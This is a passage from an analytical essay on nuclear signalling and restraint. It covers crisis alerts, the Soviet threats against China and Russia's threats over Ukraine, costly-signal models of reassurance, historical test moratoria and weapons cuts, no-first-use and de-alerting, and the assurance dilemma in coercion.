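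Soviet troops did not go to Egypt, but the alert may not have been the reason. Burr and Kimball call Brezhnev's warning a bluff and say that the alert disconcerted the Soviets but they did not react. Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon* summarises newer evidence that Soviet behaviour came from bad crisis management rather than a plan to undermine the United States. If Brezhnev never intended to intervene, the alert deterred nothing, although American officials could not have known that at the time. According to CIA papers that JTA describes, they also had intelligence about a Soviet ship that might be carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt.

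Sources disagree even about Nixon's role in the alert. In his memoirs, quoted by the Nixon Foundation (2014), Nixon wrote that words were not enough and "we needed action, even the shock of a military alert". Burr and Kimball say that he was drunk and took no part in the decision. If they are right, a Soviet analyst who treated the alert as evidence of Nixon's personal resolve would have been wrong.

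### The Soviet threats against China

The Soviet Union also made nuclear threats in 1969. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought along their river border on 2 and 15 March, Moscow raised the alert level of its nuclear missile forces in the Far East for several days. In September, Victor Louis, a Soviet writer with links to the KGB, wrote in a London newspaper that Soviet missiles were aimed at Chinese nuclear facilities and that the world would learn of a strike only afterwards. He added that there were no noticeable preparations for war in Moscow.

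Perkovich reads that last remark as a hint that the threat was mostly diplomatic. He cites Michael Gerson's 2010 study of the conflict, which found no evidence that Moscow had seriously considered a nuclear strike and concluded that Moscow was trying to push Beijing into negotiations. However, the State Department volume described by the Federation of American Scientists includes American intelligence reports from the time that Soviet leaders were considering a pre-emptive attack on China's nuclear facilities. Both accounts may be right, since officials can study an attack without coming close to ordering it.

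The Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport on 11 September and opened negotiations, but some Chinese leaders feared that the peace gesture was cover for a surprise invasion. The threats may have helped persuade China to negotiate while also making it harder for China to believe what the Soviets said in the talks.

### Do nuclear threats work?

Leaders have often given their nuclear threats more credit than the records support. President Eisenhower said in 1965 that a nuclear warning to China had played a decisive part in ending the Korean War. Burr and Kimball recount that when State Department staff checked, they found only vague messages about stronger military action. It remains unclear whether China received these messages or understood them as nuclear threats. Nixon, who had been Eisenhower's vice president, concluded from this supposed success that nuclear threats could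 work. Khrushchev drew a similar lesson from the Suez crisis of 1956, although Britain was already calling off its invasion of Egypt when he hinted at a nuclear attack on it.

Two statistical studies from 2013 seem to disagree about whether nuclear weapons help a state get its way, though counting many cases should be more reliable than trusting leaders' memories. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* examined more than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001 that were meant to change another state's behaviour, for instance by making it give up territory. It found that threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* used 52 observations from crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely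 to get its way.

Kroenig's argument is about how much risk each side will accept. Suppose, as before, that a state values a port at 100 points and would lose 10,000 in a nuclear war. If staying in the crisis brings a chance *r* of war and otherwise wins the port, the state expects 100(1 − *r*) − 10,000*r* points, compared with zero for giving way, so it should stay only if *r* is below about 1%. If a larger arsenal would let it destroy many of the rival's weapons and halve its own losses to 5,000 points, it could accept a risk of about 2%. The rival should then give way first, unless it values the port more. If it valued the port at 200 points and would lose 10,000 in a war, it could also accept a risk of about 2%, which would cancel the advantage.

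Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing disputed territory, and that using them to punish a state for refusing a demand would do the attacker enormous harm. A threat to punish a state this way is therefore hard to believe unless the attacker's survival is at stake.

The studies reach different results largely because they compare different states and define success differently. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare nuclear states with all others and count only attempts at compellence, which means making a rival do something or undo something it has done. Kroenig compares nuclear states with one another and also counts a state as successful if it kept what it had. Nuclear weapons could do little to help a state take things from others even if having more of them helped in a confrontation between nuclear powers.

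The Cuban missile crisis shows why it is hard to isolate the effect of a larger nuclear arsenal. Norris reports that Khrushchev and his advisers knew that American strategic nuclear forces outnumbered theirs by about 17 to 1. Most of the American military also thought it could destroy the Soviet forces on Cuba without nuclear weapons. The outcome fits Kroenig's theory, but it would also fit an explanation that left out nuclear weapons. Kroenig's evidence that extra warheads win confrontations rests on a small sample, because his 52 observations come from only about 20 crises. He counted each pair of opponents from both sides, and some crises involved several pairs.

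Sechser and Fuhrmann have a larger sample, but, like the historical record on audience costs, it omits cases in which the weaker side conceded before anyone threatened it. They got the same result when they tried to correct for this, though no correction can fully account for threats that nobody had to make. Their finding applies well to 1969, when Nixon wanted Moscow to take a new and unwelcome step, but less to 1973, when Kissinger only wanted Moscow to refrain from acting.

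### Judging a threat as it happens

Officials in a crisis need to know whether a particular threat is serious, and they can't learn that from an average over past cases. Voice of America counted 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich thinks only one of them was really a nuclear threat. He fears that people who hear constant talk of threats will stop reacting to real ones, or will give in to a bully who is only talking.

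He therefore separates words from actions. An allusion mentions nuclear weapons and the harm they could do without threatening to use them soon, while an expressed threat warns that their use may be imminent unless the adversary complies. A gesture is a change in nuclear forces that the sender wants others to see, and a preparation is a step towards using nuclear weapons.

For statements, he asks whether the speaker can order a launch, whether there is a clear demand, whether the state's losses meet its own stated conditions for nuclear use, and whether it would need to act at once to escape the danger. For actions, he asks whether the step is secret, very hard to detect and rare, whether it involves nuclear weapons, and whether it fits an attack better than protecting forces and personnel. The situation is graver the more clearly the answers are yes.

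On 27 February 2022, three days into the invasion of Ukraine, Vladimir Putin ordered Russia's strategic forces onto "special combat readiness". He could order a launch, and he had already warned outsiders not to interfere. But Russia was advancing into another country, had suffered nothing close to the losses that might justify nuclear use, and announced the order on television. Perkovich classes the episode as an allusion accompanied by a gesture.

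On 21 September, as Ukrainian forces were routing Russian troops in the Kharkiv and Kherson regions, Putin said that Russia would use all available weapons if its territorial integrity were threatened, and added, "This is not a bluff." American intelligence, which had intercepted Russian military communications, told President Biden that there was up to a 50% chance of Russia using nuclear weapons if its lines collapsed and its control of Crimea was in doubt. The estimate applied only if both happened. If the chance of that had been 20%, for example, the risk of nuclear use by that route would have been at most 10%.

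Perkovich rates this episode as urgent, but outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Officials have not described the intelligence, and Perkovich acknowledges that there are no public details of any physical steps Russia took. He has heard only vague suggestions that Russia may have been readying shorter-range weapons. A government can use his tests to organise what it knows, but journalists and the public could not have answered several of them in the case that mattered most.

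Counting the yes answers is also not a reliable way to use the tests. Macron's submarine deployment was unannounced and rare, and it involved nuclear weapons, so three of the five answers are yes, yet Perkovich considers it a gesture of resolve. France was not under attack and had made no threat, and submarines are harder to destroy at sea. Secrecy is a reasonable warning sign because an attacker would want to hide its preparations, but a government that knew its rivals reasoned this way could prepare openly and hope to pass this off as a gesture.

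Western governments responded differently to Russia's nuclear threats. After Putin's warning at the start of the invasion, the French foreign minister reminded him that NATO was also a nuclear alliance. The Biden administration avoided nuclear allusions and called Russia's irresponsible. In late October 2022 Putin denied any need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and in November leaders of the G20, a group of major economies that includes Russia, declared nuclear threats inadmissible. Russian forces withdrew from the city of Kherson that month without using nuclear weapons. Perkovich doesn't try to measure whether the threats made Western governments more cautious about arming Ukraine, so his judgement that one threat was serious isn't evidence that it worked.

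Public talk of nuclear danger has been even less reliable in South Asia. After four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, President Trump said the United States had stopped a nuclear conflict. During the fighting, Pakistan's military had announced a meeting of the authority that oversees its nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then said no meeting had taken place. By Perkovich's tests, the announcement was a weak signal because it contained no explicit demand and the government disowned it within hours. He cites Pakistani and Indian analysts who concluded that neither country made a nuclear threat or thought the other had. He also finds no credible threat from the top leaders of either country in the crises of 1999, 2002, 2008, 2016 or 2019.

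This restraint may partly reflect how the two governments treat each other's signals. When Pakistan tested nuclear-capable missiles during the crisis of May 2002, India's foreign ministry dismissed the tests as "antics" for a domestic audience. A warning can also fail to reach the other government in time. During the crisis of 1986–87, a leader of Pakistan's nuclear programme told an Indian journalist that Pakistan would use the bomb if its existence were threatened, but the journalist delayed publication for several weeks while looking for a newspaper that would pay more for the interview.

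Some American analysts want more and better signalling of this kind. *Foreign Policy*'s *The U.S. Military Needs to Relearn Nuclear Signaling* (2025) argues that the United States should again be able to move nuclear forces quickly and visibly in a crisis, partly to convince allies who doubt its protection and might otherwise build their own nuclear weapons. Developing new American weapons instead would take years and cost billions. The argument is strongest when the aim is to reassure allies, who want to see the forces and have little reason to fear them.

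Nuclear signals in 2025 were often confusing, even to people trying to understand them. In August, Trump said he had ordered two "nuclear submarines" into position after hostile remarks by the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev. He didn't say whether he meant nuclear-armed submarines or only nuclear-powered ones. In October, Russia announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, neither of which involved a nuclear explosion. Trump responded that the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis", which could have meant testing missiles or exploding warheads. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said on 2 November that the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions. Three days later, Putin told his officials to draw up proposals for possible preparations to resume Russian nuclear tests.

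## Showing restraint: renunciations, moratoria and reciprocal cuts

The statements about testing in late 2025 cast doubt on restraint that had lasted more than thirty years. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, although no treaty in force forbids it to test underground. Other countries can detect explosions, so they know it has stopped, but they can only guess why. It may want to slow the arms race, or it may already have all the test data it needs. Restraint reassures a rival only if a state with worse intentions would have acted differently.

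### When a concession is convincing

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) uses the theory of costly signals to work out when a state can prove that its intentions are peaceful. Suppose a state offers to scrap some missiles, and its rival will relax its guard if it thinks the offer is sincere. A peaceful state would gain 50 points from the cooperation that follows, while an exploiter, which only wants to catch its rival off guard, would gain 30. If a state loses 40 points by scrapping the missiles, a peaceful state ends up 10 points ahead and an exploiter 10 points behind, so only a peaceful state will do it. As in the port example, the offer separates the two types only when the loss is between 30 and 50 points, because both would accept a smaller loss and neither would accept a larger one.

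This works because the exploiter has less to gain. But if a surprise attack on an unguarded rival were worth 80 points, an exploiter would accept a larger loss than a peaceful state could. This is a real worry with weapons that might disarm a country in one blow. A peaceful state can address it by choosing a concession that hurts an exploiter more. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) gives the examples of cutting military investment, passing up an easy chance to expand, and buying mainly defensive weapons. If the missiles are useful mostly for attack, a peaceful state might lose 40 points by scrapping them, and an exploiter 100.

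Scholars known as offensive realists doubt that suitable concessions exist. They think anything painful enough to deter an exploiter would leave a peaceful state too exposed, so states must assume the worst about one another. Kydd's answer was to start with something small. In this version of the model, two states meet twice, and each time they choose whether to cooperate without knowing what the other will do. A peaceful state scores 3 if both cooperate, 2 if it cheats a cooperative partner, 1 if neither cooperates and 0 if its partner cheats it. An exploiter scores 3 if it cheats a cooperative partner and 2 if both cooperate. A number *a* multiplies all the scores in the first meeting, so a small *a* means low stakes in that meeting.

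Suppose that peaceful states cooperate in the second meeting only if both sides did so in the first. An exploiter that cooperates at first gives up *a* points, whichever type of state it meets. If its partner is peaceful, it can then cheat in the second meeting and gain 2 points. If *t* is the chance that the partner is peaceful, an exploiter benefits from faking cooperation only when *a* is less than 2*t*. A peaceful state that cooperates at first loses *a* points if it meets an exploiter and gains *a* + 2 if it meets another peaceful state. It will therefore cooperate at first when *t*(*a* + 2) is more than (1 − *t*)*a*.

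When *t* is one third, both conditions for telling the types apart hold if *a* is between about 0.67 and 2. When *t* is one tenth, *a* must be between 0.2 and 0.25. So some first step would always work, however deep the distrust, but deeper distrust requires a smaller step and leaves less room for misjudging its size.

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, play this game for money, at about 33 cents a point. The players knew the odds that their partner was peaceful. As Kydd predicted, pairs of peaceful players were most likely to cooperate when the stakes of the first meeting were neither very low nor very high. But they cooperated much less than the model predicted. Even when each player had a two-thirds chance of being peaceful, at most 54% of these pairs cooperated. When the chance was one third, peaceful pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time at the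 middling stakes, where cooperation should have been most likely. Some players were too pessimistic. Peaceful players who held back when they should have cooperated guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who took the risk.

Governments have advisers who might catch such mistakes, but no government knows the odds that its rival is peaceful, or what the rival would gain by cheating. The experiment gives some reason to think that Kydd's first step exists but that frightened people will often refuse to take it.

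### Osgood's small steps

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Charles Osgood suggested a practical way to begin, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (Osgood, 1983) lists ten rules for it. One state announces a small conciliatory step, invites its rival to respond in whatever form it likes, and carries out the step on schedule even if no response comes. The next step can be larger if the rival responds. Otherwise, the state keeps taking steps of about the same size, varying the region and the kind of weapon so that it does not weaken any one defence too much. Each step should be easy to verify, and the state always keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate.

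On Kydd's reasoning, a step small enough to be safe may also be small enough to fake. Persistence can help, because ten steps that each mean giving up 4 points would add up to 40, enough to deter the exploiter that stood to gain 30. But if the rival relaxes after five steps, an exploiter can fake all five, giving up 20 points, and still come out ahead. Osgood was also counting on the effect of responding. He believed that people in a conflict soften most when they themselves choose to make a friendly gesture, so he wanted the first state to invite a response without specifying it.

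Osgood also thought that threats and conciliatory steps destroy each other's credibility, so a government should not mix them. This is hard to reconcile with his rule about keeping the means to retaliate, unless a rival can distinguish between having a weapon and threatening to use it. *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (Bunn, 2023) explains that Osgood did allow a measured response to a hostile move, strong enough to show that the new policy was not weakness.

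### Four attempts at restraint

Three of the four best-known attempts concerned nuclear weapons, and the other concerned biological weapons. The tactical weapons in the third case are short-range nuclear weapons meant for use on the battlefield or at sea.

| Step | Cost to the sender | What the rival could see | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's pledge not to test in the atmosphere, 1963 | Low, since underground tests could go on | Any test in the atmosphere | Soviet pause in testing | Test ban treaty within two months, then parallel cuts |
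| Soviet test moratorium, 1985–87 | Rising, as the United States went on testing | All but small underground tests | Refusal, with an invitation to observe an American test | No joint halt, but talks on verification |
| US cuts in tactical weapons, 1991 | Modest, since the armed forces had less use for the weapons | Some withdrawals, with no agreed inspections | Similar Soviet cuts eight days later | Very large cuts on both sides, never written into a treaty |
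| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Low, since nuclear weapons remained | Destruction of stocks, but not all laboratory work | Soviet support for a ban | A treaty in 1972, which the Soviet Union secretly broke |

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy called for a new attitude towards the Soviet Union. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, he announced that talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. His staff had consulted Soviet officials informally beforehand. The Soviet government stopped jamming American radio so that its citizens could hear the speech, and printed the full text in its main newspapers. By Osgood's account, Khrushchev welcomed the speech five days later and said that he had halted production of strategic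 bombers. Within ten days of the speech, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and on 25 July negotiators initialled a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. In the following months, both sides announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for nuclear weapons.

Osgood considered this the only real test of his strategy, and a success. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions*, Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But the test ban talks were already scheduled, and the missile crisis had given both leaders good reason to want an agreement. A single case can't show whether the speech produced the agreement or only made it easier to reach. The pledge itself proved little, because a state planning to develop new weapons underground could have made it too.

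Mikhail Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union for less than five months when he announced that it would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August 1985. He extended the moratorium several times, to 19 months in all, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, find several reasons why the Reagan administration refused to join in. Khrushchev had begun a moratorium in 1958 and abruptly broken it three years later, and American officials were determined "never to be taken in again". They also believed that Moscow had hurried through an unusual number of tests just before the 1985 moratorium. Above all, the Americans would have lost more from a joint halt, because they were in the middle of developing a new generation of nuclear weapons while the Soviet programme had slowed down.

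Gorbachev wrote privately to Reagan only a day before he told the world, and American officials took this as proof that he wanted publicity more than an agreement. Washington then rushed to announce its own offer first, inviting Soviet experts to visit the Nevada test site. The Soviet news agency dismissed the invitation as a distraction. The American suspicions had some basis, since a Soviet paper written for the 1986 Reykjavik summit described how limits on testing could hold back American work on space weapons.

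The moratorium seemed to involve little sacrifice in 1985 but involved more by 1987, and the political scientist Alan Collins argues that Soviet persistence began to wear down Western distrust. That would support Osgood's rule about carrying on without a response, but Gorbachev was also making larger concessions, which could have changed American minds instead. In 1987 he accepted the INF Treaty, which eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, call the treaty hugely unequal for the Soviet side. They also report evidence that Reagan and his secretary of state took Gorbachev's 1986 proposal to abolish nuclear weapons seriously but met resistance from their own government and from allies, so a state may believe a signal and still fail to answer it.

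The 1991 initiative came five weeks after a failed coup against Gorbachev by Soviet hardliners, which left US President George H. W. Bush worried about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. On 27 September Bush announced that, whatever Moscow did, the United States would eliminate its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar commitments, plus a one-year halt to nuclear testing and the removal of 503 intercontinental missiles from alert.

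Bush gave up less than it seemed. The navy already wanted to take nuclear cruise missiles off its surface ships, and the Gulf War had just shown how much precise conventional weapons could do, though the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, objected that some of the weapons reassured allies. In Moscow, many senior officials doubted that the American offer was genuine and needed persuading. The savings may have helped, since a Soviet official estimated that the country's own cuts would save about 11 billion roubles, a significant part of its military budget. Bunn calls the result the fastest nuclear reductions ever. Of the four kinds of cost, destroying warheads is a sunk cost, unlike a moratorium, which a state can end whenever it likes.

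### The biological renunciation

On 25 November 1969, less than a month after his secret nuclear alert of October, President Nixon renounced biological weapons. He said the United States would dispose of its stocks, confine itself to defensive research, and support a British proposal for a treaty. His advisers had told him that the weapons were slow, unreliable and of little use for retaliation, for which the United States already had nuclear weapons. He was also under pressure at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. There is no sign that he warned Moscow in advance.

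The United States began destroying its biological weapons stocks in 1971, with wide press coverage, and the Soviet health minister accepted an invitation to visit a converted facility. By then the Soviet Union had dropped its demand that any treaty also cover chemical weapons. In August 1971 the two countries submitted identical drafts of what became the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system. It opened for signature in April 1972.

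The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its existing weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that did secret weapons research. By the 1980s the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases that included anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat until 1992, when Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

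It is less clear whether Soviet officials thought that Nixon was lying. Two historians of the Soviet programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, are sure that Soviet diplomats and spies followed reports that the United States was destroying its stocks. But Sergei Rogov, the director of a Moscow institute that studied the United States, told the historians that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever Washington did to prove them. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe the announcement. Bidgood and Revill note that some Russian scholars still claim American weapons research continued.

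These are memories from decades later, and disbelief is a convenient excuse for breaking a treaty. The growth of the programme doesn't settle the question either. The Soviet leadership might have wanted to keep up because it thought the Americans were cheating, or it might have believed them and welcomed the chance to be the only country with such weapons. The second motive matches the exploiter in Kydd's game, who cheats a partner because it expects the partner to cooperate.

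The renunciation was a weak signal in any case, because the United States gave up little and outsiders could not easily tell what the remaining defensive laboratories were doing. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Christopher Park argues that, for this reason, greater openness about biology may not bring greater confidence. The same difficulty affects attempts to verify restraint in AI. Park thinks governments could still give some reassurance by opening their armies' training and doctrine to outsiders, since an army that planned to use biological weapons on a large scale would need to train for it.

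### Why Moscow agreed in 1991 and Washington refused in 1985

Whether a step drew a reply depended more on what the receiver would have to give up than on what the sender gave up. Kennedy's pledge required little of the United States, and Moscow answered it within days, whereas 19 months without Soviet tests did not bring a single American pause. In 1963 the Soviet Union could stop testing in the atmosphere and still test underground. In 1991 both countries had largely finished modernising their nuclear forces and wanted to save money. In 1985 only one of them was near the end of its programme. The Biological Weapons Convention was easy for Moscow to sign because nobody would check whether it complied.

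Trust probably also mattered. By 1991 Bush had dealt with Gorbachev for six years, and the two governments had just signed a major arms treaty and cooperated against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. In 1985 hardly anyone in Washington knew Gorbachev. This fits Yoder and Haynes's finding that reassurance works better between parties who already trust each other, though Kennedy's success so soon after the Cuban missile crisis shows that relations don't have to be good. Like Kennedy, Bush also gave Moscow private notice. He sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him. Almost every advantage was present in 1991 and absent in 1985, so we can't tell from the comparison which one made the difference. Bidgood and Revill caution against generalising from so few cases.

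*Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) argues instead that policymakers look at whether a foreign leader is taking a personal political risk, for instance by defying the military, because a leader can shift other burdens onto the population. Bowen tested the idea on nine Soviet attempts at reassurance between 1955 and 1988, which did not include the 1985 moratorium, and judged that American officials read Soviet intentions correctly in five and wrongly in four. The idea only partly fits 1991, since Gorbachev overrode sceptical officials but Bush had the support of most of his own military.

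Osgood wanted each step announced publicly, so that world opinion would press the rival to respond, but in 1985 the publicity was a large part of why the offer looked insincere. Tong Zhao, another contributor to the annex, argues that governments seeking restraint should now give up the credit and let countries outside the rivalry take the lead. He cites the 2022 American promise not to conduct destructive missile tests against satellites, which scores of countries supported but Russia and China did not.

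A more recent Russian offer failed for a reason that Kydd's model would predict. In February 2019, just after the United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty and announced it was leaving, Russia promised not to deploy the banned missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. If the accusation was true, Russia was keeping the missiles it already had while asking NATO to hold back, so a cheat would gladly have made the same promise. Russia had also displayed the disputed missile to foreign officials, but most NATO governments ignored the event. Dmitry Stefanovich, also writing in the annex, believes the moratorium, which Russia ended in August 2025, still slowed the missile race in Europe, though he acknowledges the argument that Russia was merely unable to build more missiles.

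### No-first-use and de-alerting

A state that makes a no-first-use pledge promises to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. China has made this pledge since its first nuclear test in 1964, and in 2024 it proposed that the other nuclear powers join it. If rivals believed such a pledge, they would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, and so less reason to launch one themselves in a crisis. Critics object that nobody can verify it. A state can usually use the missiles it keeps for retaliation to strike first, and a leader could break the promise in minutes. The Soviet Union made the same pledge in 1982, and Russia withdrew it in 1993.

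China gives up little by pledging not to use nuclear weapons first, because it has long said it needs them only to deter nuclear attack. The United States would give up more, because it has promised to defend allies and has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first to do so. Some of those allies fear that an American pledge would encourage China to attack them with conventional forces. By Kydd's logic, Beijing would find the pledge more convincing because the United States was giving up more, but the allies would bear much of the loss.

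Defenders reply that a pledge can shape things a rival can observe. A state that trains its forces only for retaliation, or stores its warheads apart from its missiles, will find it harder to strike first. Zhao suggests that other governments should ask what China's proposal would forbid instead of dismissing it. A pledge might or might not cover threats to use nuclear weapons first, or a warning explosion during a crisis. Bunn prefers a narrower American promise never to use nuclear weapons first unless the survival of the country or a treaty ally was at stake. That would worry allies less, but it would not apply in the desperate situations where a rival would most want it to hold.

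De-alerting goes further than a pledge because it physically delays a launch. In *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, Brown and Lewis list methods such as pinning open a missile's safety switch, piling several metres of soil over its silo, or removing the warhead and storing it elsewhere. The main purpose is to prevent a war by mistake. During a Russian missile attack, the US president would have at most about twelve minutes to decide on a response. In 1995, Russian warning crews reportedly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an attack. De-alerting would also show restraint, since a state that has covered its silos with soil can't launch a surprise attack from them at short notice.

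George W. Bush and Barack Obama both called for taking missiles off high alert as presidential candidates, but neither did so in office. Obama's 2010 review of nuclear policy concluded that an enemy might attack before the United States had finished putting its missiles back on alert. If two rivals each need 24 hours to make their missiles ready and one secretly starts six hours early, it will have six hours in which only it can fire. Both know this, so each has a reason to start at the first hint of trouble.

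The danger depends on how much a state would gain by starting early. A six-hour lead in returning land-based missiles to alert is worth much less if both states also have submarines at sea that could retaliate at any time. This is the argument for Bunn's proposal to take only some American missiles off alert. Bush's decision to stand down bombers in 1991 is a precedent, although relations were then so good that nobody had reason to race.

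Brown and Lewis accept that a race to re-alert could be dangerous and propose changing the plans instead of the missiles. The president would order the military to prepare for retaliation over several days, so that nobody had to decide within minutes. Some forces would stay on alert. This might well reduce the risk of a mistaken launch, but it would do less to reassure a rival, who can see soil on a silo but not a change in the president's orders.

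## Why a threat also needs a promise

A state making a threat also has to promise not to carry it out if its rival complies. Political scientists call this promise an assurance. Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment* (1966) that "One more step and I shoot" works as a threat only if it also means "And if you stop I won't". Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. A state that halts its nuclear tests or piles soil on its silos wants its rival to believe that it means no harm. An assurance is a narrower promise, because a state making a threat can't expect anyone to believe that it means no harm.

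A deterrent threat almost automatically assures the other side that it will be spared if it complies. Soldiers who guard a line and hold their fire while nobody crosses it visibly keep that promise every day. Compellence is harder because the punishment has often begun already, so the threatener must promise to stop it. A rival that withdraws a mile also can't know that it won't be told to withdraw another. Schelling had the same problem with his children. When he hinted to one that bad behaviour might make him angry, another would say "Daddy's mad already", which ruined the threat.

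### When complying is worth it

Suppose a state would suffer damage *D* if its opponent carried out a threat, and would lose *c* by complying. It believes the chance of punishment is *p* if it defies the threat and *q* if it complies. Its expected loss is *pD* if it defies the threat and *c* + *qD* if it complies, so it does better to comply when (*p* − *q*)*D* > *c*.

If *D* is 100, *c* is 30, *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.1, the left side comes to 40 and the state complies. If the opponent then makes a show of force that raises *p* to 0.7 and *q* to 0.45, the left side falls to 25 and the state defies. The expected loss from defying has risen from 50 to 70, but the expected loss from complying has risen more, from 40 to 75.

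Moving an army to the border tends to raise both chances, because it makes an attack easier whether or not the target gives way. To raise *p* alone, the threatener must make punishment more likely only after defiance. A minefield does this, since the mines explode only if somebody crosses the line. A public pledge to punish one specific act also does this, because a leader who ignored the act would look weak, but the pledge would give the leader no reason to attack a target that complied. Lowering *q* works equally well. If the opponent in the example could bring *q* down to 0.3 after its show of force, the left side would return to 40.

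A more severe threat can make up for a weak assurance, but only if *p* is greater than *q*. With *p* at 0.7 and *q* at 0.45, the state would comply if the damage were above 120. If *p* and *q* were equal, no amount of damage would be enough. The condition also assumes that an attack does the same damage whether or not the state complies, but a state that has given up its weapons may suffer more. The target decides using its own estimates of *p* and *q*, which the threatener can only guess.

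### The assurance dilemma

In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Reid Pauly (2024) named this problem the assurance dilemma. Steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the assurance less believable. This may help to explain why powerful states' threats so often fail. Pauly's book *The Art of Coercion* (2025) cites estimates that American threats have succeeded only 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on how one counts.

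A target may suspect that the threatener will attack even if the target complies. In 1941, Japan kept negotiating with the United States after it had decided on war. Even a sincere threatener may be unable to keep its promise of restraint, because it may not control everyone who can inflict the punishment. At Fort William Henry in 1757, a French general agreed terms with the surrendering British garrison, but France's Native allies rejected the terms and attacked the British as they left.

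The same punishment may also be used to enforce several demands. In the 1980s South Africa faced sanctions over apartheid and pressure over its nuclear programme, and its leaders concluded that giving way on the nuclear issue would bring no relief. Finally, a concession may reveal something that makes the threatener angrier. According to Pauly, Iraq destroyed its banned weapons programmes after 1991 but admitted only what it thought inspectors already knew. Saddam Hussein came to believe that nothing he did would end the sanctions (in his view, *p* and *q* were both close to 1), and told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

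Pauly recommends giving each demand its own punishment, keeping potential spoilers out of the bargaining, and telling the target what one already knows. Britain and the United States did some of this with Libya. Pauly found that the 2003 invasion of Iraq made Muammar Gaddafi ask for more assurance, although many people credit the invasion for his decision that year to give up his nuclear programme. The two governments privately showed him intelligence from the smuggling network that supplied him, so that he knew he would reveal little by confessing. He took the deal, and eight years later American and British air power helped to overthrow him.

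Pauly counts 21 attempts to stop or limit a nuclear programme by threatening sanctions or force. The target conceded something in 15 of them, about twice the usual success rate for coercion, though the 15 include partial and temporary concessions. Pauly's evidence for the assurance dilemma comes from four case studies, of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, rather than from this count. The studies use documents and interviews to judge what leaders believed when they conceded or refused, which is better than inferring their beliefs from the outcome. However, assurances often improved at the same time as other things, such as the rewards on offer, and their effects are hard to separate in so few cases.

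In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro describe a March 2018 survey experiment in which 1,028 Americans read about an imaginary crisis in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan, and threatened provocations against American forces in the region if it refused. The researchers randomly varied which country had the stronger forces there, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more. Participants then rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to challenge the American presence both if the United States refused and if it gave way.

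Military superiority made China's threat more credible by about 0.4 points and its assurance less credible by about 0.2. A record of keeping its agreement made the assurance more credible by about 0.3 points, had no detectable effect on the threat's credibility, and made participants about 13% less willing to resist. A reputation for restraint therefore seems to make promises more believable without weakening threats. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) predicts that such a reputation would also help make American promises about powerful AI believable.

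But superior power also made participants less willing to resist, because it raised *p* more than it raised *q*, so strength doesn't always backfire. The typical participant gave China only an even chance of carrying out its threat, which left room for *p* to rise. A country whose threats everybody already believes has less to gain from a show of force. Pauly considers fear of immediate punishment a greater obstacle to a bargain than fear of future demands, but the survey mainly measured the latter, since it asked whether China would challenge American forces "at a later date" after a concession.

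### The commitment trap

A public pledge can raise *p* without raising *q*, but it may also force whoever made it to act, as with the bluffer in the port example. Scott Sagan's article *The Commitment Trap* (2000) is named after this problem. An enemy can estimate in advance what weapons the United States has, what interests it has at stake and what it would lose by retaliating. A president's threat changes none of these, but it increases the damage that doing nothing would do to the president's reputation. The threat therefore deters only by making the president more likely to carry it out.

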